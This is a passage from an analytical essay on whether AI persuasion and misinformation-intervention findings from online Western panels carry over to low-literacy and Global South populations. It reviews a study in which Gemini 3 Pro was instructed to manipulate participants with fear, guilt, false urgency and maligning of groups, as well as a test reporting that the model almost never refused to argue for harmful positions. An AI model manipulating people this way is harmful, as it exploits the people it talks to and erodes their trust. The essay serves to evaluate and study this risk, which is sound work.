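Both mechanisms could also operate in the same person. Let $r$ be the share of an argument that someone takes in, and $a$ the number of points that person would move after taking in all of it. If the effect grows in proportion to what gets through, then

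$$\text{effect} = r \times a$$

Suppose panel members take in 90% of a typed argument and would move 10 points if they took in all of it. They then move 9 points. Suppose weak readers take in only 30% but would move 20 points if they took in all of it, because they have less knowledge to check it against. They then move 6 points, so they would look harder to persuade in a typed test. If a voice message raised the share they take in to 80%, they would move 16 points, nearly twice as far as the panel moved with text. A reassuring result from a text chatbot could therefore badly understate how much a voice system would persuade weak readers.

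### The case that panel results cannot predict effects elsewhere

Badrinathan and Chauchard (2024), in *Researching and Countering Misinformation in the Global South*, doubt that results carry over in either direction between the Global North and the Global South (the mostly lower-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania). They note that 84% of the world's people live in countries the United Nations considers less developed, while over 80% of experiments on countering misinformation took place in the Global North. They argue that many Western findings probably do not generalize, and attribute this to a few features.

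| Feature of many Global South countries | What follows from it | What Badrinathan and Chauchard want researchers to do |
|---|---|---|
| People rely on messaging apps | Most imported remedies, such as warning labels and changes to feeds, do not fit | Design remedies for encrypted apps |
| Weak states: poor information | Reliable official sources may not exist, and private or elite interests are more likely to control the media | Measure belief in ways that suit the place, and work through communities |
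| Weak states: danger of violence | False beliefs can have more dramatic consequences | Take care when showing people falsehoods without correcting them |
| Partial internet access | Online panels leave out many groups | Recruit face to face or through messaging apps |
| Platforms answer to nobody | Companies do not work with researchers and may be part of the problem | Avoid depending on platforms alone |

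Partial internet access weakens persuasion tests the most. Badrinathan and Chauchard warn that online panels in countries with partial access represent only "a small, privileged subset" of the population. Panel members tend to be more educated, and may also know more about politics and have more digital literacy (skill in using devices and judging what they find through them). Women are heavily underrepresented online in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Ronzani makes the same criticism of the 16-country study of COVID-19 headlines, whose participants may have been "lookalikes of WEIRD populations" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic).

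People in weak states have less to check a claim against. Where the government rarely provides reliable information and powerful interests control the newspapers, people turn to relatives and acquaintances, who may correct a falsehood or pass it on. Even a graduate there may struggle to check what a chatbot says. Country could therefore affect how easily a chatbot persuades people, separately from literacy, and a study that compared only good and poor readers within Britain would not detect this.

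The danger of violence has more bearing on how much harm a shift in belief does than on how large the shift is. Badrinathan and Chauchard cite lynchings in India linked to rumours on WhatsApp. Google's threshold for harmful manipulation depends on severe harm, so a shift in belief that would be harmless in Britain might count for more where rumours get people killed. The points about messaging apps and platforms mostly concern remedies. Encryption can stop a company from reading a message and adding a warning label, but it does not make the message itself more or less persuasive.

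The essay gives good reasons to expect AI persuasion to work differently in these countries, but it reports no measurement of the difference. Most of the experiments it reviews tested ways to protect people against misinformation. They include media-literacy trials in India and Pakistan, which had disappointing average results.

### Age and education in Indonesia and India

Badrinathan and Chauchard also point to findings that contradict Western expectations. In *Who believed misinformation during the 2019 Indonesian Election?*, Mujani and Kuipers (2020) report eight nationally representative surveys from the 2019 presidential campaign. Younger, better-educated and wealthier voters were more likely to believe false stories. This held for stories about both candidates, so the reason can't simply be that one candidate's supporters were younger and richer.

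In the Indian example, Badrinathan (2021) surveyed people in person in a large town for *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*. Older and less liberal respondents showed better discernment, which is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. In North America, according to Badrinathan and Chauchard, older adults and conservatives are more vulnerable.

Both findings describe outcome levels, not treatment effects. Educated Indonesians may have believed more false stories because they followed the campaign closely and came across more of them. The Indian age pattern may not be a reversal, since Ronzani cites a meta-analysis of 31 studies in which older people were better at telling true news from false and education made no significant difference. That analysis had no category below secondary school, so it doesn't show how very little schooling affects this ability.

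In the surveys, belief in Indonesia's rumours was not concentrated among poor and less educated voters, so a government that relied on Western research to target its corrections could have sent them to the wrong people. If age and education don't reliably identify who believes falsehoods, there is little reason to expect them to identify who is easy to persuade.

It is less clear how far the sceptics take this view. Ronzani, who calls for a study of "world misinformation", wants experiments with community organizations, attention to local radio and religious networks, and trials repeated across regions. Ronzani also recommends building interventions from interchangeable parts that people can adapt to each place, which makes sense only if some parts work in more than one place. The Carnegie Endowment likewise rejects the idea that every country is too unusual to generalize about, because many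 share similar politics or ways of communicating. On this milder reading, effects elsewhere cannot yet be predicted because nobody has taken the necessary measurements.

The stronger claim, that prediction is impossible in principle, could be tested. Researchers would forecast the effect in a new population from the panel result and a few known facts, such as reading skill, language and phone access, and then run the experiment there. A record of accurate forecasts would refute the claim.

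### The facts in dispute

The disagreement comes down to a few questions that experiments could answer:

- Do similar people in different countries respond alike to the same message? Panels can help here, because their members read about equally well everywhere. Large differences would favour the sceptics before anyone had recruited a single person who can't read.
- Within one country, does the effect grow or shrink as reading skill falls? The understatement view predicts that it grows once people have understood the message, and the overstatement view that it shrinks because they often have not. Coppock would expect little change among people who had taken in the same information.
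- Does hearing an argument have the same effect as reading it? If weak readers resist typed arguments but not spoken ones, their resistance was only a reading problem.
- Does a model argue as well in other languages as it does in English? This depends on the model more than on the listener, so the answer could change with the next release.
- How much of the effect survives when nobody is paid to listen, other people are in the room, and a relative or pastor has already given an opinion?

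## AI manipulation compared in Britain, the United States and India

Google DeepMind has run the same kind of AI persuasion test in Britain, the United States and India, so its study is the most direct evidence on whether a Western result carries over to a poorer country. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) report results for one model, Gemini 3 Pro, from 10,101 people, with 3,590 in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

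Indian participants differed from the others on nearly every measure, and Akbulut and colleagues concluded that results from one region may not generalize to another. They may well be right, but Indians might have answered differently even without the AI, so their comparison does not establish whether the AI was more or less persuasive in India.

### How the study worked

The team ran nine experiments, one for each combination of the three countries and three subjects (public policy, finance and health). Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100. They then learned more about the question, either by exchanging typed messages with Gemini for at least five turns or by turning over information cards on the screen. Finally, they rated their view again and had two chances to act on it, one involving money.

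| Subject | What people rated | Action without money | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a national policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to split a sum between a steady fund and a risky one | Ask to see a financial adviser | Stake an extra bonus on the chosen split |
| Health | Preference between two supplements | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

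The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, which participants learned only at the end.

About a third of the participants saw the cards, and the rest talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal such as turning the person against a policy. In half of these conversations, the researchers told Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other half, they specified no tactics and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

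The cards were one-sided too. In the policy experiments, for example, each participant read six arguments that all supported the policy or all opposed it. The results therefore measure how much more effect a conversation has than a few one-sided cards. Gemini's effects would probably look larger against a control group that saw no arguments, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues used in Britain.

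Participants in the policy experiments also had to stay in their browser window, so that they couldn't discover that the campaign groups were invented. This left them little chance to check Gemini's claims. One argument for expecting larger effects elsewhere, that panel members can look things up, therefore applies less to these experiments.

### How much the AI changed beliefs and actions

Akbulut and colleagues counted people whose beliefs were strengthened or flipped. A belief counted as strengthened if the person started on the AI's side, or exactly in the middle, and moved at least half the remaining distance to the AI's end of the scale, such as from 60 to 80. It counted as flipped if the person started on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

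They reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, 316 of the 644 people who talked to the AI with manipulative instructions strengthened their belief and 328 did not. In the control group, 99 of 588 did and 489 did not. The odds ratio is therefore

$$\frac{316/328}{99/489} = \frac{0.9634}{0.2025} \approx 4.76$$

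An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the AI did no better than the cards. The share of people who strengthened their belief rose from 17% to 49%, an increase of 32 percentage points. That made them about 2.9 times as likely to do so, not 4.76 times, because the ratio of 4.76 compares odds rather than probabilities.

The effect was much smaller in the other two subjects. The last column of the table gives the odds ratio for the AI that had a goal but no instruction to manipulate.

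| Subject | Strengthened belief after cards | Strengthened belief after AI told to manipulate | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Odds ratio, AI given only a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 99 of 588 (17%) | 316 of 644 (49%) | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) | 3.53 |
| Public policy | 312 of 666 (47%) | 371 of 660 (56%) | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) | 1.39 |
| Health | 315 of 546 (58%) | 333 of 567 (59%) | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) | 0.73 |

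Among people who talked to the manipulative AI, beliefs strengthened most often in health and least often in finance. The odds ratios rank the domains in the opposite order because they compare the AI with the cards, which did little in finance but worked about as well as the AI in health. The health cards quoted supposed users of the supplements, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people found these reviews more appealing than the analysts' views on the finance cards.

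Gemini also seems to have argued badly about health. Participants rated it less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to the information it was given. When it was given only a goal, it strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did.

Flipped beliefs followed the same order, with odds ratios for the manipulative AI of 3.44 in finance, 2.10 in policy and 1.42 in health.

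People's actions changed less than their opinions. On policy, 40% signed the petition after talking to the manipulative AI, compared with 34% after reading the cards. Donations to the campaign groups rose from 12% to 15% and orders for a trial supplement from 10% to 11%, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The clearest change involving money was in finance, where the share of people staking their extra bonus rose from 52% to 62%. But they staked it on their own final split between the funds, whether or not that split followed Gemini's advice, so the increase may partly reflect greater confidence after a long discussion.

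### Manipulative tactics and success

The study also measured propensity, or how often Gemini used manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, and "othering and maligning", which means turning a person against another group. They counted tactics only in the policy conversations. Gemini used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when they had told it to manipulate and in 8.8% when they had not. The rates were more than twice as high in conversations with simulated participants.

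A second language model did the counting. It was right on 95% of examples that outside experts had labelled as clearly manipulative or clearly not, but it agreed with human raters on only 57% of harder cases, which an earlier version of it had flagged as manipulative.

People disagreed about the hard cases too. On a small sample, the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.15 between the experts and the model, and slightly below zero between the experts and ordinary raters. The exact figures of 30.3% and 8.8% therefore depend on how the judge treats borderline replies. The gap between them is more reliable, because the same judge marked both sets of conversations and found manipulative replies more than three times as often in one as in the other.

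Despite the extra manipulation, the AI with manipulative instructions did not outperform the AI without them on any of the four policy measures by more than chance could explain. It did better on some belief measures in finance and health, but the researchers did not count tactics in those conversations.

People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it maligned a group or cast doubt on what the people and institutions around them say. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. These are only correlations, because the researchers randomized Gemini's instructions and not the individual tactics. For example, Gemini may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting, and their resistance would then explain both the appeal and its failure.

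A model's willingness to persuade is a separate matter. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a 2026 test by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, found that Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused to argue for harmful positions, whereas its predecessor had attempted to do so 35% of the time. Such tests need only transcripts, so developers could run them in any country without recruiting participants. But the three-country study suggests that a model's tactics do not predict its success, so developers would still have to test people to estimate the danger.

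### What the country comparison found

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether each of the four outcomes in each of the three subjects was equally common in all three countries, and found a difference every time. They then compared the countries in pairs, adjusting for the number of tests.

| Outcome | Significant differences, India against Britain or the US | Significant differences, Britain against the US |
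|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Flipped belief | 4 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Action without money | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Action with money | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 22 of 24 | 5 of 12 |

Britain and the United States were therefore indistinguishable in 7 of 12 comparisons, while India differed from one or the other in 22 of 24. (These counts come from the paper's table of results. Its text gives the British-American figure as 9 of 14.)

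On policy and health, Indians were less likely than Britons and Americans to strengthen their beliefs, but more likely to take both kinds of action. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on policy and to donate.

The researchers compared countries after pooling everyone in each one, including the third who never talked to the AI. Their tests therefore compare outcome levels rather than treatment effects, so the differences between countries do not show that the AI affects Indians differently.

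### Why a difference in level need not be a difference in effect

The invented figures below show the effect of pooling. As in the study, a third of the people in each country see cards and two thirds talk to an AI. The last column shows the share of all participants who change their view, which is the only number the country tests use.

| Country | Changed view after cards | Changed view after AI | Rise, in points | Odds ratio | Everybody pooled |
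|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 35% | 15 | 2.15 | 30% |
| B | 40% | 55% | 15 | 1.83 | 50% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 0 | 1.00 | 40% |
| D | 20% | 50% | 30 | 4.00 | 40% |

In countries A and B, the AI changes the minds of an extra 15 people in every 100. But the pooled shares are 30% and 50%, a gap that chance would almost never produce with 900 people in each country. A researcher would therefore report a highly significant difference between the countries, even though the AI added the same number of points in both.

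Pooling can also hide a real difference between countries. The AI has no effect in country C and is very persuasive in country D, but the pooled share is 40% in both, so the test would find no difference. Pooled results therefore can't show that Britain and the United States respond alike, even on the seven comparisons where their results were indistinguishable.

Better data also would not settle whether the AI's effects in countries A and B are equal, because the answer depends on the scale. Both effects are 15 percentage points, but the odds ratios are 2.15 in A and 1.83 in B. If the odds ratio in B were also 2.15, the AI would raise the share there from 40% to about 59%, or 19 points. When two countries start from different levels, a nonzero effect generally can't be equal on both scales, so anyone who claims an interaction between country and AI needs to say which scale they mean. Points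 are easier to interpret for judging harm because they give the number of extra people persuaded per 100.

One result suggests that baseline differences between countries explain at least part of the Indian pattern. For actions involving money, the statistical evidence of a gap between India and Britain was strongest in health. Across the three countries together, though, Gemini hardly affected whether people ordered a trial supplement. About 10% did so after reading the cards, and 10% or 11% after talking to Gemini. Gemini could have caused the national gap only by raising orders considerably in one country while lowering them in another. A simpler explanation is that the Indian participants were more willing to try a supplement whatever they had just read.

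### Other reasons the Indian answers could differ

The policy questions differed by country. Indian participants considered replacing farm subsidies with cash, setting a national minimum wage, and treating gig workers as employees. Britons considered taxes on private schools, high-speed rail and police use of facial recognition, while Americans considered public broadcasting, work requirements for public health insurance and facial recognition. None of the Indian policies appeared in the British or American experiments. People in any country may hold firmer opinions about a minimum wage than about a rail line, so differences between the Indian results and the others could partly reflect the choice of policies.

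The funds also differed. The steady Indian fund might gain about 12% in a good year and lose 5% in a bad one, while the steady Western fund might gain about 8% or lose 2%.

The health results allow the most direct comparison, because the paper describes a single set of supplements and reviews for all three countries. India differed from both Britain and the United States on all four health outcomes, so differences in materials cannot explain all the variation between countries. However, participants chose whether to consider sleep, digestion or inflammation, and the mix of choices may have varied by country.

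Rating habits could also matter if people in one country tend to choose numbers nearer the ends of a scale. Someone who starts at 90 counts as having a strengthened belief at 95, while someone who prefers moderate numbers and starts at 60 has to reach 80. A 10-point increase would count for the first person but not the second. People's tendency to agree to requests may also vary by country, which would help explain how Indians could strengthen their beliefs less often and still sign and donate more. If the treatment effect were simply stronger or weaker in India, beliefs and actions would be more likely to shift in the same direction.

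The stakes are hard to compare because the paper reports the Indian bonus inconsistently. The main text gives the extra bonus in the finance experiment as £1, $1 or ₹180, but the instructions in an appendix give ₹60 for India. The appendix is probably right, since its payout table and quiz questions also use ₹60, and ₹180 is the most an Indian participant could take home. If the bonus was really ₹180, Indian participants had three times as much money at stake as the appendix indicates.

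According to the appendix, Western participants were warned that they could lose half their stake if the investment did badly, while Indian participants were told they could lose "part or all" of it. But the payout table, which everyone had to study, shows a loss of half in every country.

The Indian sample was also far from representative of India. Akbulut and colleagues recruited crowdworkers in all three countries, and everyone in the AI groups had to hold a typed conversation. People in the finance experiment also had to answer quiz questions about how returns of 3% and 14% would affect their payout. The paper doesn't say which language the Indian participants used, but it prints all the study materials in English. One card in the subsidy experiment warned that "many poor and illiterate farmers" might struggle to collect cash payments. Illiterate farmers could not have read the card or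 typed to the AI, so the study did not measure how an AI would affect them.

Since the participants in all three countries read well enough to work online, researchers couldn't attribute a different effect in India to low literacy.

### What a better comparison would need

The missing analysis is simple. For each country, a researcher would subtract the share of people who changed their view after the cards from the share who did so after talking to the AI, and then compare the results:

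$$(\text{AI} - \text{cards})_{\text{India}} - (\text{AI} - \text{cards})_{\text{Britain}}$$

A result of 10 points would mean that the AI's advantage over the cards was 10 points larger in India. Calculating this requires counts for each experimental group within each country. The paper reports counts by group only for all countries combined, and compares countries only for all groups combined.

Akbulut and colleagues say they aim to release their data. King wrote, when announcing the study, that Google DeepMind was releasing all the materials needed to run experiments with the same method. Those materials would let others repeat the study but not reanalyse its data. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public dataset and no reanalysis by country.

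The policy data might not reveal much about differences between countries. If participants split evenly between the groups, the difference between the British and Indian effects on strengthened beliefs would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The AI's average advantage over the cards was only about 9 points, so the effect could be twice as large in one country as in the other without the study detecting it. The finance data are more promising because the margin would be about 10 points and the AI's average advantage was 29. That would be enough to detect whether the AI was, say, half as effective in India as in Britain.

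Even then, the result would depend on how convincing participants found the cards. If Indians found them more convincing than Britons did, the AI's advantage over the cards would be smaller in India, even if the conversations were equally persuasive in both countries. A control group that read about an unrelated subject would avoid this problem, and would also show the effect of a conversation compared with hearing no argument.

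### How Google uses the method

Google used a version of this test to judge whether Gemini 3 Pro was safe to release, four months before the paper appeared. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company recruited 610 people in Britain through Prolific. It had 421 of them talk to a model instructed to persuade them and given manipulative tactics it could use, while the other 189 saw cards. The model influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but showed no statistically significant increase over its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical capability level for harmful manipulation, and the efficacy results behind that decision came only from British panel members.

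Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 compared with a control without AI, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. This was below the company's alert threshold, which is set low enough to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. The card does not give the threshold or any results by country. Because Gemini 3 Pro reached 4.76 in finance in the March paper, the card must summarize a narrower set of tests. Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on harmful manipulation that includes testing by outside evaluators.

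A maximum odds ratio is hard to apply across countries because the number of extra people influenced depends on how many would act anyway. If 10% of people would donate after seeing the cards, a ratio of 3.6 raises the share to 29%, or 19 extra people in every 100. If 40% would donate, the same ratio raises the share to 71%, or 31 extra people. The country tests in the March paper show that these baseline rates differ between India and the West. So even if the odds ratio were identical everywhere, a model that passed Google's test could change the behaviour of many more people in one country than in another.

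## Online samples and rural samples in misinformation experiments

Google DeepMind's Indian participants read well enough to work online, so their results cannot show how people who read little would respond. Misinformation researchers have come closer to testing this. One team gave similar advice, in the same language, to an online sample and a largely rural sample in India, and only the online sample became more sceptical of false news. This is direct evidence on whether online results carry over to poorer people in the same country, but it bears only indirectly on AI persuasion because the advice taught people to judge news rather than arguing for a particular claim.

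### The same tips online and in villages

*A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) tested tips that Facebook had shown to users in 14 countries. The tips offer simple rules, such as being suspicious of shocking headlines. Participants in the US read ten tips, and those in India received six. Facebook helped pay for the Indian research but had no role in designing or analysing it.

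The American sample came from the polling company YouGov, which chose panel members to resemble the national population. Both Indian surveys were in Hindi and took place around the 2019 general election. The online participants came from paid panels, and 76% were college graduates. For the rural sample, the researchers drew names at random from the voter rolls of four constituencies in Uttar Pradesh, one of India's poorest regions. Only 6% were college graduates. Interviewers visited them and read everything aloud, because many people there read poorly.

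A random half of each sample received the tips. Everyone then rated the accuracy of true and false headlines on a four-point scale. The table shows how much the tips changed belief in the false headlines and how much they changed discernment (the gap between belief in true and false headlines).

| Sample | People | Belief in false headlines, change in points (95% confidence interval) | Discernment, change in points (95% confidence interval) |
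|---|---|---|---|
| United States, online | 4,907 | −0.20 (−0.24 to −0.16) | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.19) |
| India, online | 3,273 | −0.13 (−0.18 to −0.08) | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.11) |
| India, rural | 3,744 | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.04) | 0.01 (−0.05 to 0.06) |

The intervals are calculated from the article's standard errors. The rural figures are approximate, calculated by adding the reported gap between the two Indian samples to the online result.

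Guess and colleagues also report the gains in discernment as percentages, 26.5% in the United States and 17.5% in the Indian online sample. Each percentage is relative to the gap between true and false headlines in the control group, which was about 0.55 points in the United States and 0.36 in India. The American gain was more than twice the Indian one in points, a larger difference than in percentage terms. The American gain was still detectable about three weeks later, while the Indian gain was not.

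The treatment effect for false headlines clearly differed between the two Indian samples, with a gap of 0.12 points (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.19). The evidence for a difference in discernment is weaker than the usual summary, "worked online, failed in villages", implies. That gap was 0.06 points (−0.02 to 0.13), so the tips may have improved discernment equally in both samples. Online participants became more sceptical of true headlines as well as false ones, so their gain in discernment was small and hard to distinguish from the rural sample's result.

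The false-headline result shows how much an online sample can overstate an effect. Suppose 30% of a region's adults resemble the online participants and 70% resemble the rural ones. An official relying on the online result would expect the tips to lower belief in false headlines by 0.126 points. The actual reduction would be about 0.3 × 0.126 + 0.7 × 0.008 = 0.043 points, about a third of what the official expected.

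### Why the rural result might differ

The interviewers read both the tips and the headlines aloud, so low literacy is unlikely to explain the result by itself. Schooling could still have mattered. For example, people used to studying may find it easier to remember six abstract rules and apply them a few minutes later.

The researchers checked understanding with a quiz on the tips. On the first attempt, 28% of the online Indians and 24% of the rural ones answered every question correctly, compared with 66% of Americans. The gap between the two Indian samples is too small to explain why the tips worked in only one of them. If the tips affected only people who passed the quiz, then the tips lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.47 points among online Indians who passed and by about 0.04 points among rural Indians who passed.

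The treatment also differed between the online and rural groups. Online participants could reread a tip, while rural participants heard it from an interviewer. The researchers shortened some of the spoken tips and removed advice about web addresses.

The tips' relevance may explain more of the difference between the samples. In the online sample, 90% used WhatsApp, compared with 11% in the rural one. Advice on judging posts is of little use to people who never see them, and rural respondents may have been unfamiliar with rating headlines. When Guess and colleagues looked only at WhatsApp users, the tips had similar effects in both samples. But only about 410 rural respondents used WhatsApp, and they were split between two groups, so the rural estimate is very imprecise.

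The measurements may not be equivalent either. Rural participants gave their ratings to an interviewer in person, and rated 62% of false headlines and 72% of true ones as accurate, compared with 49% and 63% in the online control group. Some rural participants may have believed more of what they heard. Others may have agreed out of politeness, which would make their ratings a weaker measure of any change in belief.

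Finally, although the rural survey was larger than the Indian online survey, it had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting an improvement in discernment as large as the one the tips produced online. It had a high chance of detecting an online-sized effect on false headlines, so a small sample cannot explain that null result.

The samples also differed in age, caste and interest in politics, and the researchers had chosen the rural constituencies partly for their religious polarization. The experiment shows that an online result can fail to predict a rural one, but we can't tell from it how much of the failure was due to literacy.

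### Digital skill and reading skill

A trial in Pakistan helps to separate the effects of low digital literacy from those of low literacy. Ali and Qazi (2021), in *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions*, recruited 750 social media users at home in low- and middle-income areas of Lahore. They describe this population as having low digital literacy, but participants did not generally have low literacy. The median participant had completed grade 12, and 63% said they could read English on social media.

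The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 250. One group watched a three-minute video in Urdu about untrustworthy sources, doctored images and emotional language. Another watched the video and then got personal feedback from an interviewer, who told them which of three false stories they had judged correctly earlier and pointed out the clues in each. The control group received neither. Everyone judged new stories about a week later, and again four to six weeks after that, seeing each story in print and hearing it in Urdu.

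The video alone had no significant effect, and Ali and Qazi (2023) report the same result in the version later published in the *Journal of Development Economics*. Adding feedback improved recognition of false stories by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary), enough to move a typical person from the middle of the control group to above about 56% of it. Across true and false stories together, the gain was 0.076 standard deviations and only marginally significant.

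People do not seem to have improved just by calling everything false. The feedback group labelled 59% of stories false, against 54% in the control group, and random guessing at that rate would have made them worse at spotting false stories. But the feedback group also got more time and attention from an interviewer, so the trial cannot show whether the personal content of the feedback made the difference.

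The gains went mainly to people who were already skilled with their phones. The effect was nearly twice the average among people with high digital literacy, but 0.07 standard deviations among those with low digital literacy, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

Women gained little from the feedback and, if anything, became more doubtful of true stories. The evidence suggests that reading skill was not the main obstacle. Women had as many years of schooling as men, and more of them could read English on social media (69% compared with 57%), but fewer could connect to the internet (75% compared with 91%) or search online. Other differences between men's and women's lives could also explain the result. Still, a study that measured only schooling would have missed this pattern, which matters for external validity because panel members probably have plenty of both reading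 skill and digital skill.

### One hour and four months of teaching

If brief advice fails, longer teaching might work. Two experiments in the Indian state of Bihar had very different results.

| | One-hour training | Four-month course |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,224 adults in the city of Gaya | 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages |
| Teaching | One home visit | Four 90-minute classes, plus homework |
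| Subject | Political rumours, during an election | Health misinformation |
| Control group | Learned about plastic pollution | Took English classes |
| First test | About two weeks later | In the weeks after the course |
| Average effect on judging news | No significant effect | 0.32 standard deviations |

Badrinathan ran the one-hour training in May 2019. Interviewers showed people how to trace a photograph with a reverse image search and how to use a fact-checking website. They then explained why four viral stories were false and left a sheet of tips. Two weeks later, participants judged 14 new stories, 12 of them false. On average, trained participants did no better than the control group.

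The sample excluded people without internet access. Participants had to own a phone, have had working internet for six months and use WhatsApp, and only 20% of the households approached had anyone who qualified. Participants correctly judged an average of 9.91 of the 12 false stories. Fewer than 10% of them believed half of these stories, which left little room for the training to improve their judgments.

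The average also conceals opposite effects. On stories that favoured the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the training helped people who did not support the party to identify an extra 0.277 false stories. BJP supporters identified 0.135 fewer. Supporters made up about 68% of the sample, so the average effect on these stories was

$$0.68 \times (-0.135) + 0.32 \times 0.277 \approx 0$$

A national campaign could produce no average change and still shift two groups in opposite directions. The BJP result also resembles the backlash that Coppock calls rare to nonexistent, but Badrinathan cautions that it needs to be confirmed. The result appeared only for pro-BJP stories, and at the height of an election.

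*Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a four-month course that began in November 2023. The researchers worked with a state agency, which promoted the course as official and certified. Teachers held the classes in community libraries and used discussion, printed materials and role play, such as practising how to respond when a parent repeats a false claim. Pupils in the control villages took four English classes on a similar schedule. Only about 19% of the pupils used the internet, and 11.5% had their own phone.

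After the course, pupils judged eight health claims, only two of which the classes had covered. The gain of 0.32 standard deviations came mostly from rejecting false claims, such as the claim that cow urine cures COVID-19. Pupils also relied less on unproven remedies, but overall they were no more likely to choose a newspaper subscription over an entertainment magazine or to volunteer to correct rumours. The estimates count everyone in the villages assigned to the course, although the average pupil attended about three of the four classes.

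About four months later, the researchers telephoned 2,059 of the pupils and one parent or guardian of each.

| People tested | Subject | Gain in discernment, in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Health | 0.26 (0.17 to 0.35) |
| Pupils | Politics | 0.31 (0.21 to 0.41) |
| Parents and guardians | Health | 0.27 (0.16 to 0.38) |

The political stories had spread during the 2024 election, and the course had avoided politics entirely, so pupils had apparently learned a way of judging claims that they could apply to other topics. Amar and colleagues also found no consistent difference between households that supported different parties. But they had to infer party support from what local leaders said about each caste group, so they could easily have missed a split like the one in Gaya.

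The parents are closer to the low-literacy adults missing from AI persuasion tests. The typical mother had one to five years of schooling, and the typical father had six to nine. The parents did not attend the classes, but their children brought home summary sheets and assignments that involved talking to the family. The parents' improvement suggests that people with little schooling can get better at judging claims when someone they know passes on the teaching. The researchers could establish this spread only for health claims.

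Teaching time may not explain why the six-hour course succeeded and the one-hour session failed, because the course also had younger participants, a less contentious subject, classmates, government backing and carefully selected teachers. Pupils had volunteered, and the researchers recruited separate teachers for the control classes, so some of the effect could be due to better teaching. Household internet access made no consistent difference to the gains, which suggests that people who are offline can still benefit from a course designed for them.

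Amar and colleagues warn against assuming that the same lessons would work in ordinary schools elsewhere. They also describe their effect as much larger than the 0.11 standard deviations that Guess and colleagues found in an online sample of Indians. But that figure covers only belief in false headlines, so it is not comparable with a gain in discernment.

### The wider pattern

Blair, Gottlieb and colleagues reviewed nine randomized trials of media literacy teaching in the Global South for Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024). Four found benefits, two found no effect and three had mixed results. One of the four successes, a five-day text-message course in Kenya, had effects that lasted at least seven weeks. Amar and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they write that every earlier trial of this kind in the Global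 South had produced null results.

Findings from three of the nine trials suggest that people with more education or digital literacy benefit more. Only one of the three compared them with people who had less in the same experiment. The others tested only educated people, or tested educated and less educated people in different ways, as Guess and colleagues did. So the trials do not establish that low literacy itself makes people harder to teach.

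The review also did not find that intensive teaching worked better than brief advice. Of the four successful programmes, two were brief, one was intermediate and one was intensive. But the review came out before the results of the Bihar course, and it noted that none of the trials it covered was as intensive as some real programmes.

Blair and colleagues' wider review of 176 estimates of the effects of different remedies confirms that most of this research comes from the Global North. Media literacy research is less concentrated there. Democratic Erosion reports that nine of the 16 media literacy trials identified in earlier work took place in the Global North.

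### What trials of protection can show about persuasion

Media literacy teaching and AI persuasion both try to change beliefs, but they require different things of people. To benefit from a media literacy tip, a person must remember a general rule, notice when it applies and use it on an unfamiliar claim. To be persuaded by a chatbot, a person typically has to accept a single claim, and researchers usually measure the result minutes later. A population that gains nothing from tips could still be easy for a chatbot to persuade.

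In the Gaya trial, direct argument about a specific claim may have worked where general instruction did not. Right after interviewers explained why certain stories were false, fewer than 5% of people believed either of the two they were asked about. Two weeks later, the same training had not improved their judgement of new stories. The evidence is thin, because few people may have believed those two stories before the training.

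A null result from a media literacy trial can also point in opposite directions, depending on the reason for it.

| Why the tips had no effect | What this would suggest about an AI's argument |
|---|---|
| People did not follow the tips | They might not follow the AI either, so it would persuade less |
| They saw no use for the tips | An argument about something they cared about could still persuade them |
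| They had little practice in checking news | The AI's false claims would face less scrutiny, so it might persuade more |
| They distrusted the stranger giving the advice | An unfamiliar chatbot would persuade less, but a familiar voice might not |

The rural result in Uttar Pradesh is compatible with every row. In the earlier formula, an effect equals the share of a message someone takes in times how far the whole message would move them. The experiment shows only that this product was close to zero for belief in false headlines. The quiz is a rough measure of the share taken in, but how far the whole message would move someone depends on the message, so a person's response to advice about headlines is weak evidence of how they would respond to an argument about vaccines or land rights.

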